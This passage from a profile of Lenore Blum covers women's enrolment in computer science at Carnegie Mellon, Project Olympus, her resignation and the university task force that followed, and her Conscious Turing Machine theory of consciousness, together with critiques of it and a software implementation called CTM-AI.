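The share of women among new computer science students rose, fell and rose again. The figures up to 2014 come from *Class of 2018* (2014), an article in The Piper, the university's staff newspaper. Frieze and Jeria Quesenberry give the later figures in *How Computer Science at CMU Is Attracting and Retaining Women* (2019).

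| Year of entry | Women's share | Size of class |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | nearly 40% | not given |
| 2008 | 21% | not given |
| 2012 | 29% | not given |
| 2013 | 34% | not given |
| 2014 | 41% | 138 |
| 2016 | 48% | 166 |
| 2017 | just over 49% | 205 |
| 2018 | just under 50% | 211 |

Women@SCS can hardly explain the first rise, because the students who entered in 2000 had applied within months of its founding and most would never have heard of it. Two earlier changes fit the timing better. Fisher had told the admissions office that previous programming experience did not predict success in the degree, and the office stopped asking for it. The office kept its high standards in mathematics and science, and began to look for future leaders, as the dean, Raj Reddy, had requested. Fisher and Margolis also discussed the gender gap with 240 high-school computer science teachers who came to summer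 workshops between 1997 and 1999. Blum and Frieze credit both changes, and link the increase in women directly to the workshops. Fisher and Margolis, whose advice on the curriculum Blum rejected, were therefore responsible for a good part of the increase.

Like Blum's fast route into calculus at Mills, the change in admissions stopped gaps in girls' earlier training from keeping them out. By 2005, according to Blum and Frieze, half of the high-school students taking advanced mathematics were girls, but few girls had spent years programming. Admitting students based on their mathematics opened the degree to a much larger group of women. Blum and Frieze also wanted high schools to replace the Advanced Placement course in computer science, which they thought taught little beyond the quirks of a programming language. Blum co-founded CS4HS, a set of workshops for high-school teachers that Google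 later spread to other countries.

After 2000 the share of women fell by almost half, so the support network Women@SCS, which ran the whole time, was not enough to keep it up. The Piper partly attributes the fall to the collapse of the dot-com boom, which cut applications to computer science across the country. But a general fall in applications would change the balance between men and women only if it put women off more than men, or if the university chose differently among the remaining applicants.

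The second rise is harder to explain. Computer science had become popular again, and students of biology or economics could see a use for it. Popularity alone cannot fully explain the rise, since women's share of computer science degrees nationally went only from 14 percent in 2012–13 to 17.9 percent in 2016. At Carnegie Mellon, the entering class also grew by 73 students between 2014 and 2018, 49 of them women, so the school could reach parity while still admitting more men than before.

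The school could also be selective, since nearly 7,000 people applied for the class of 166 that entered in 2016. Blum told CNNMoney that nobody had talked of lowering the bar, and that test scores rose every year along with the number of women. Rising scores make it unlikely that the school was taking weak students. But with about forty applicants for each place, an admissions office can balance a class and still raise its average scores. The obvious check would be to compare how many men and women applied, received offers and accepted them, but none of these accounts gives those numbers.

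Women@SCS has a better claim to have helped women once they arrived. Women received 22 percent of Carnegie Mellon's computer science degrees in 2012–13, about the same as their share of the students who entered in 2008. Frieze and Quesenberry also report that men and women graduate at the same rate. At the earlier peak, however, women were nearly 40 percent of the students who entered in 2000 but only a third of the 2004 graduating class. Some women may have left computer science, or men may have transferred into it.

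Harvey Mudd College in California took the opposite approach, redesigning its curriculum, and did about as well. It credited the redesign when its share of women in computer science rose from 10 percent in 2006 to 40 percent in 2012. Slotter (2023), in *Advancing Gender Equity in Undergraduate Computer Science Education*, treats both schools as success stories. Carnegie Mellon's results show that a school can attract women without making its core courses more applied, and Frieze and Quesenberry add that those courses became more theoretical over the years. But the results don't show that Harvey Mudd was wrong to change its courses. The two schools also differed less than Blum's slogan suggests, because Carnegie Mellon did change its first year, adding several starting points in programming for students with different backgrounds and a weekly course in which faculty described their research.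 Both schools are private and can select their students, so a large state university might not get the same results from either approach.

### Project Olympus

Blum's other large project at Carnegie Mellon was Project Olympus, which she founded in 2007 to help faculty and students turn research into businesses. It was a "proof-of-concept" centre, meaning that it worked with people who had an idea or a prototype but did not yet know whether anyone would pay for it. By its own description, it also aimed to create a "climate, culture and community" in which talent and ideas could grow. This is close to the thinking behind Women@SCS, since a student with a good idea may need introductions and advice as much as further technical training.

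Olympus had an incubator, offered small "Spark Grants", and held public Show & Tells where people from the university presented their work to the wider community. Blum helped bring in I-Corps, a National Science Foundation programme that teaches researchers to test whether their inventions have a market. In 2010 she wrote a white paper that contributed to a successful bid for a $15 million grant, which enabled the university to open its Center for Innovation and Entrepreneurship in 2012. She was co-director by the following year, according to The Piper's *Personal Mention* (2013). The centre later became the Swartz Center for Entrepreneurship, and she was its faculty director.

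Carnegie Mellon's tribute to Blum, written around the time she left, reports that over half of the university's start-ups since 2007 had come through Olympus and that more than 205 companies had launched. That is about 18 a year. These figures show that Olympus became the usual route for founders on campus. Its effect is harder to judge, because some of those founders would have started companies anyway, and the tribute does not report how many of the companies survived, how much money they raised or how many people they employed.

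### The resignation

In August 2018 Blum announced in a letter that she was resigning, effective 31 August 2019. She alleged "professional harassment" and "sexist management" under a new management structure for entrepreneurship at the university. Manuel, who had won the Turing Award in 1995, resigned at the same time.

She explained further in a September interview with Tracy Certo of the local news site NEXTpittsburgh. She said the trouble followed a change in how the Center for Innovation and Entrepreneurship was run. She alleged that she then faced sexist treatment and that other women were excluded from the project's activities. The managers she criticised do not appear to have responded publicly, so hers is the only detailed account of events inside the centre. Giving up a distinguished chair suggests that she was sincere, but it doesn't show whether an impartial investigator would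 have agreed with her.

The university's president, Farnam Jahanian, promised an investigation. On 22 August he announced a task force on campus climate. A newspaper story that Carnegie Mellon lists among its press coverage presented the task force as a response to the two resignations, but his instructions, *The President's Charge to the Task Force on Campus Climate* (2018), mention only "recent events". He asked the task force to find ways to make the university more inclusive and respectful, and to review how quickly and how well the university dealt with alleged incidents.

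The task force was therefore not set up to judge Blum's complaint. It was also not very independent of the procedures it had to review, because Jahanian, in his message of 26 September, named the university's chief human resources officer as one of its three co-chairs. The task force could, however, hire an outside adviser.

Blum doubted that committees achieve much, but this one produced a report with eight recommendations in June 2019, and the university acted on them. Carnegie Mellon University's *President's Task Force on Campus Climate Implementation Steering Committee Closing Report* (2023) lists a new vice provost for diversity, equity and inclusion, who started in April 2021, and a fund that had spent $7.5 million and led to 13 confirmed faculty hires. The university also introduced anti-bias training for search committees and commissioned a study of faculty pay, which found no statistically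 significant gap between men and women.

Little of this addresses Blum's allegations about how managers treated people. None of the eight recommendations is specifically about handling complaints, though Jahanian had asked about that directly. The nearest measures in the closing report are an ombudsperson for staff, hired in 2021, and a survey of why faculty stay or leave. Her scepticism on this point looks justified. The vice provost's title has since changed to "Community, Culture and Engagement", according to the university's current page on inclusion.

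The university does not seem to have published any outcome of the investigation. Neither the closing report nor the tribute mentions Blum's complaint, though the tribute thanks her at length for her work on entrepreneurship and for women in computing. Universities usually keep personnel matters confidential, so the lack of a public finding is not evidence that an investigator either upheld or rejected her allegations.

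After leaving Pittsburgh, Blum went back to Berkeley, where she and Manuel continued their research on consciousness. The University of California made her a professor in residence in electrical engineering and computer sciences, almost half a century after it had declined to renew her lectureship in mathematics.

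## How did she come to study consciousness, and why does she think conscious AI is inevitable?

Manuel Blum was interested in the brain long before he and Lenore studied it together. As a student at MIT, he worked in the laboratory of Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had devised a mathematical model of the neuron with Walter Pitts in 1943. Turing's machine had inspired their model, which led to the neural networks behind modern AI. The Blums cite this history as a precedent for applying theoretical computer science to the mind.

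Their first joint paper on consciousness, published online in 2020 and in a journal the next year, introduced the Conscious Turing Machine (CTM) and used it to explain pain and pleasure. They then addressed vision, dreams and free will in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022). They claimed that conscious AI is inevitable in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024), which they have since revised. In the abstract of an early draft, they based the claim on the model's agreement with other theories. In the later abstract, they added that the model explains known phenomena, gives insight into machine feeling and is "clearly buildable".

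The Blums had already announced a longer monograph in 2022, and the revised 2024 paper gives the monograph's date as 2026. *CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which both Blums co-wrote, cites their articles but no book, so the monograph had probably not appeared by then.

### A theatre without a director

The model starts from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls it probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. Baars compares the mind to a theatre, where a huge audience of unconscious specialists sits in the dark, doing tasks such as recognising faces and retrieving words. Information becomes conscious when it reaches the small lit stage and is broadcast to the whole audience. The idea grew largely out of models of thinking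 developed at Carnegie Mellon by Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy, who later became dean of computer science.

The CTM defines the theatre mathematically. Its audience is 2²⁴ processors, about 16.8 million, which the Blums chose to roughly match the number of columns of cells in the human cortex. Despite the model's name, the processors are not Turing machines, which would be too slow at looking things up in memory. The stage holds a single *chunk* of information. At every clock tick, each processor submits a chunk containing the processor's address, the time, a short message called the gist, and a value. The value's size indicates how important the message is, and its sign indicates whether the message is good or bad.

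The chunks then meet in a knockout tournament with random results. In each match, a chunk's chance of winning is proportional to its magnitude, ignoring the sign. The winner goes up a round and takes the loser's magnitude with it. Suppose there are only four chunks, with values 8, −4, 3 and 1, and that 8 meets −4 while 3 meets 1:

| Value | Chance in the first match | Chance in the final | Overall chance |
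|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8/12 | 12/16 | 1/2 |
| −4 | 4/12 | 12/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The 12s and 4s cancel, so each chunk's chance of winning is its own magnitude divided by the total, 16. Its starting position therefore makes no difference. If 8 had met 1 first, the 8's chance would have been 8/9 × 9/16, which is again 1/2. The Blums wanted this property, which tennis tournaments lack, because processors in a machine or a brain cannot change places. They made the results random because otherwise a chunk valued 1,025 would keep one valued 1,024 from winning for as long as both values lasted.

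The full tournament takes 24 ticks, and one tick later every processor receives the winner. The winning chunk also carries two totals, in this example 16 for the magnitudes and 8 for the signed values, which give each processor an idea of the machine's overall state.

In one variant, the Blums give the machine a temperament by adding a fixed fraction *d* of each chunk's signed value to that value's magnitude. With *d* = 1/2, the chunk valued −4 counts as only 2, and its chance of winning falls from 25 to 10 percent. With *d* = 1, no negative chunk can win, and the Blums call the machine manic. With *d* = −1, only negative chunks can win, and they call it "hopelessly depressed". They predict from this that electric shock therapy will prove as useful for mania as for depression. This was a fairly safe prediction, because psychiatrists already use the therapy for severe mania.

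The CTM has no central executive, which the Blums regard as their main departure from Baars's theatre model. They object that an executive would need a way to identify which processor could solve each problem, and that Baars does not explain how it would do this. Their example is a man at a party who cannot remember a woman's name. In a CTM, the processor that needs the name broadcasts the question to all the others, so the machine does not have to identify in advance which one can answer. One processor retrieves the fact that they met in a neuroscience class, and another wrongly suggests that the name starts with S. An hour later, a third produces "Tina". A learning rule then lowers the values that the mistaken processor gives its guesses.

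Processors can also communicate without the stage. When two of them win in consecutive ticks, a direct link forms between them. A CTM learning to ride a bicycle has to broadcast nearly everything at first, but once enough links exist, it rides without conscious attention until something gets in its way. The Blums also add to Baars's theory a model of the world, constant prediction and correction, and an internal language called Brainish.

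### The infant machine's first pain

The Blums explain Brainish by imagining a newborn robot with a CTM for a brain. It has no words or links, and its model of the world is a single blob that stands for everything, including the robot. One processor monitors the robot's oxygen. As the level falls, it submits chunks with empty gists and increasingly negative values until one of them wins. If the value is beyond a certain threshold, built-in rules require every processor to examine the chunk and spend as much time as possible making the value less negative. None has a method for doing this, so those that control the body try anything. The limbs flail and the robot cries, which opens its lungs and returns the value to normal, and the robot learns that crying helps.

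Every processor stores every broadcast chunk, so the gauge's address and the time are enough to find this one again. That pair becomes the robot's first word for pain. All Brainish words are pointers of this kind, and a gist can contain up to eight of them. When the robot later skins its knee, the new chunk includes the old word for pain, which points back to the struggle for air. Brainish words also label things in the model of the world. For example, the robot moves its left leg in the model, detects that the real leg has moved, and after several repetitions labels the leg SELF.

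The Blums define two kinds of consciousness in this machine. *Conscious attention* occurs when all processors receive a chunk simultaneously. *Conscious awareness* occurs when all of them also unpack the chunk, which means reading its contents and looking up every Brainish word in the gist. In 2022 they used "conscious awareness" for receipt alone. They identify awareness in the newer sense with subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain or to see the colour red. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the problem of explaining why physical processes produce such experience at all.

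Two axioms connect the machine to experience:

1. When all processors receive a broadcast chunk simultaneously, the machine has a single, unified experience.
2. When all of them unpack the chunk, the machine has a unique subjective experience. The chunk's value, adjusted for the overall totals, determines how strong and how pleasant or unpleasant it is. If the gist contains Brainish words, the experience blends those that belong to their meanings.

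The Blums prove from their axioms that whenever the machine is consciously aware of a chunk, it has a unified subjective experience of this kind. Awareness means receiving the chunk and unpacking it. Receiving it gives a unified experience by the first axiom, and unpacking it gives a subjective one by the second. The infant's oxygen chunk has a large negative value, so the experience is intense and unpleasant.

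This argument's claims about experience come only from its axioms, so the theorem is no evidence that the machine feels anything. The opposite axiom, that unpacking a chunk produces no experience, would imply just as directly that the infant feels nothing, even though the infant would still cry, breathe and learn exactly as before.

The Blums acknowledge this. In 2022 they wrote that their definitions "do not prove that the CTM is conscious" in the ordinary sense, and they now call the second axiom a "working" one. They start from a few assumptions and see what follows, so the axioms need support from the rest of the case for conscious AI.

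### The argument for inevitability

The Blums argue that the CTM fits the main scientific theories of consciousness, reproduces phenomena associated with it, accounts for feeling and can be built. From this they conclude that conscious AI is inevitable.

The Blums find that their Conscious Turing Machine fits nearly every major theory of consciousness. Its world model resembles the simplified picture of its own attention that Michael Graziano thinks the brain constructs, and its cycles of prediction and correction resemble predictive processing. The Blums say these theories are compatible at the level of underlying principles, which is all they look for, rather than locations in the brain. Rival researchers usually present the theories as competitors.

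This makes agreement easy to find, but it can hide the most important disagreement. Integrated information theory, for example, equates consciousness with a certain kind of physical cause-and-effect structure. The Blums say that the CTM's feedback and interconnections would give it a high score. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025), who works on integrated information theory, describes an analysis of a small standard computer whose causal structure was nothing like that of the system it simulated. If the theory is right, an ordinary computer could therefore run a perfect CTM without having the experiences that the Blums attribute to it. The Blums agree that a machine's inner workings matter, not just its behaviour, but they mean the organisation of the computation, whereas integrated information theory is concerned with the physical circuits.

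The argument from known phenomena is better developed. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can respond to objects they insist they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. In a CTM this would happen if the vision processor could no longer get its chunks to the stage but its old links still carried information to the processors that control movement. The explanation shows how information can guide action without becoming available for report, but it would apply equally well to a machine that had no experience.

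The Blums also make a prediction about pain asymbolia, in which people know they are in pain but do not suffer from it. A CTM could have this condition if its sketch of an injured knee had the label SELF but not PAIN, or PAIN but not SELF. Other researchers had proposed each explanation separately, and the Blums suggest that both kinds of patient exist, which clinicians could check. Finding both would support the Blums' account of how the brain represents pain, but it would not explain why the represented pain hurts.

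Albantakis praises the Blums for trying to state the minimum requirements for experience, but objects that they leave the "feeling of consciousness" itself unspecified. This problem is harder to avoid with small models. The number of processors in a CTM is adjustable and the axioms set no minimum, so a machine with just the four processors of the example above would have experiences if it could broadcast and unpack chunks. Albantakis thinks a complete theory must either accept that such simple systems have experiences or give a principled reason for excluding them. Many supporters of global workspace theory resist the first option, but the Blums write that all CTMs have the capacity for consciousness, which suggests that they would accept it.

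Their best defence may be the view of Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish that consciousness is a kind of illusion. On this view, feelings are real, but people are mistaken about what they are, much as a film seems continuous although it consists of still pictures. A theory of consciousness then has to explain why a system represents itself as having an inner life. In the CTM, a processor can detect that the machine has often been aware and broadcast that fact, after which the model of the world labels the machine CONSCIOUS. Readers who think experience is more than this self-description will still find the explanation incomplete.

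Another objection comes from Seth (2026), who argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey also ties it to living organisms, and gives an evolutionary account of how it arose in warm-blooded animals. The Blums reply that Humphrey's account of how an animal develops a sense of self would serve as a road map for any entity, "warm blooded or not". They rewrote part of one of his chapters to fit the CTM and sent it to him. He answered that it would be great to "meld these theories", though that doesn't mean he changed his mind. The CTM has gauges for fuel, temperature and oxygen, which imitate some of what a living body does to keep itself going, but the two sides disagree about whether imitation is enough for consciousness.

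The Blums' answer rests on their view that any properly organised computing system is conscious, whether it consists of "flesh and blood or metal and silicon". Lenore Blum was interviewed on *Exploring Machine Consciousness*, a podcast from PRISM, an organisation that studies the possibility of sentient machines. According to the interview notes, if consciousness is computational, which the Blums are "betting" it is, and if mathematicians can specify the computations, then engineers can build it. This claim is more defensible than the title of the 2024 paper, because even if both conditions hold, it follows only that conscious AI is possible. For it to be inevitable, somebody must also build it, whether deliberately or by accident.

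Other researchers are wary of such confidence, whether for or against conscious AI. Schwitzgebel argues that experts do not know whether AI can be conscious, and that it is a mistake to think near-term AI consciousness obviously impossible. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, finds both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious. The same doubt applies to the Blums' claim, even though it concerns the future.

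### A working version

Yu and colleagues turned part of the model into software, using existing AI models as processors. In their system, CTM-AI, each processor examines the input, writes a gist in English and scores its own usefulness. The system picks a winner at random, favouring high scores, and broadcasts its gist to the rest. Processors with high scores form links to the winner and query one another directly. The cycle repeats until a winning score is high enough or the rounds run out.

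On a test of detecting sarcasm in 356 television clips, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model was right 71.9 percent of the time alone and 72.3 percent as the basis of CTM-AI, a difference of about one clip. The gains were much larger on tasks that required many steps. Success at web tasks such as shopping rose from 12.1 to 25.1 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for the best rival system of cooperating models. Removing the competition or the broadcast made sarcasm detection worse, so both parts contributed. With a different underlying model, however, CTM-AI reduced accuracy at recognising humour from 70.2 to 66.6 percent.

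These results support the Blums' view that a group of specialists can solve problems without a central executive. They are weaker evidence that anyone could build the full CTM. The main tests usually used fewer than ten processors, and a trial with 512 needed about 1,022 calls to AI models for one query. The system's gists are also in English, so it lacks the private language, built from its own past, on which the Blums' account of feeling depends.

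CTM-AI provides no evidence about experience, and Yu and colleagues state that they are not trying to build conscious AI. But the first axiom requires only that all processors receive a chunk simultaneously, so if CTM-AI counts as a CTM, its three-processor sarcasm detector has a unified experience at every broadcast. The Blums could say that CTM-AI is too incomplete to count, but they would then need to specify which missing parts matter.

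The same question arises for ordinary AI models. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, looked inside models that handle both images and text. They found that the models could select information about an object to suit the question asked and then use it in later reasoning, as in a global workspace. Huang and Wang use "conscious" only for these functions and make no claim about subjective experience.

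### Public statements on robots, suffering and policy

In the BBC's *The people who think AI might become conscious*, the Blums say AI could become conscious soon, perhaps once language models receive live input from sight and touch. They describe conscious AI as the "next stage in humanity's evolution". By their own definitions, though, a machine with cameras and touch sensors would also need to broadcast chunks, unpack them and develop a language from its own history. Many current models already accept images, but that is little evidence that they meet these requirements.

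Lenore Blum also discussed machine suffering with PRISM. She thinks pain asymbolia suggests that a conscious AI must be able to suffer to function, because people with the condition do not mind pain and fail to protect themselves. The CTM's design gives a reason to doubt this. Its processors work on a strongly negative chunk because a built-in rule makes them, and the rule would have the same effect whether or not the machine felt anything. If engineers could get the protective behaviour from the rule alone, they would have no practical reason to create suffering. They would still need a way to tell whether they had created it. Blum has proposed drawing ideas for a test from Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine.

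Her main contribution to policy has been through the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science. She was its president when it issued an open letter, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*, on 26 April 2023. A month earlier, another open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Association took no position on a pause. It asked technology companies, scientists and society to speed up research on consciousness so that people could understand what AI systems were becoming. It has since recommended that international AI governance support such research, and that bodies like itself advise on it. The request is reasonable because the leading theories differ on which machines could feel, although consciousness researchers stand to gain from more funding. Those differences are also a reason to treat the inevitability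 of conscious AI as a hypothesis to test.
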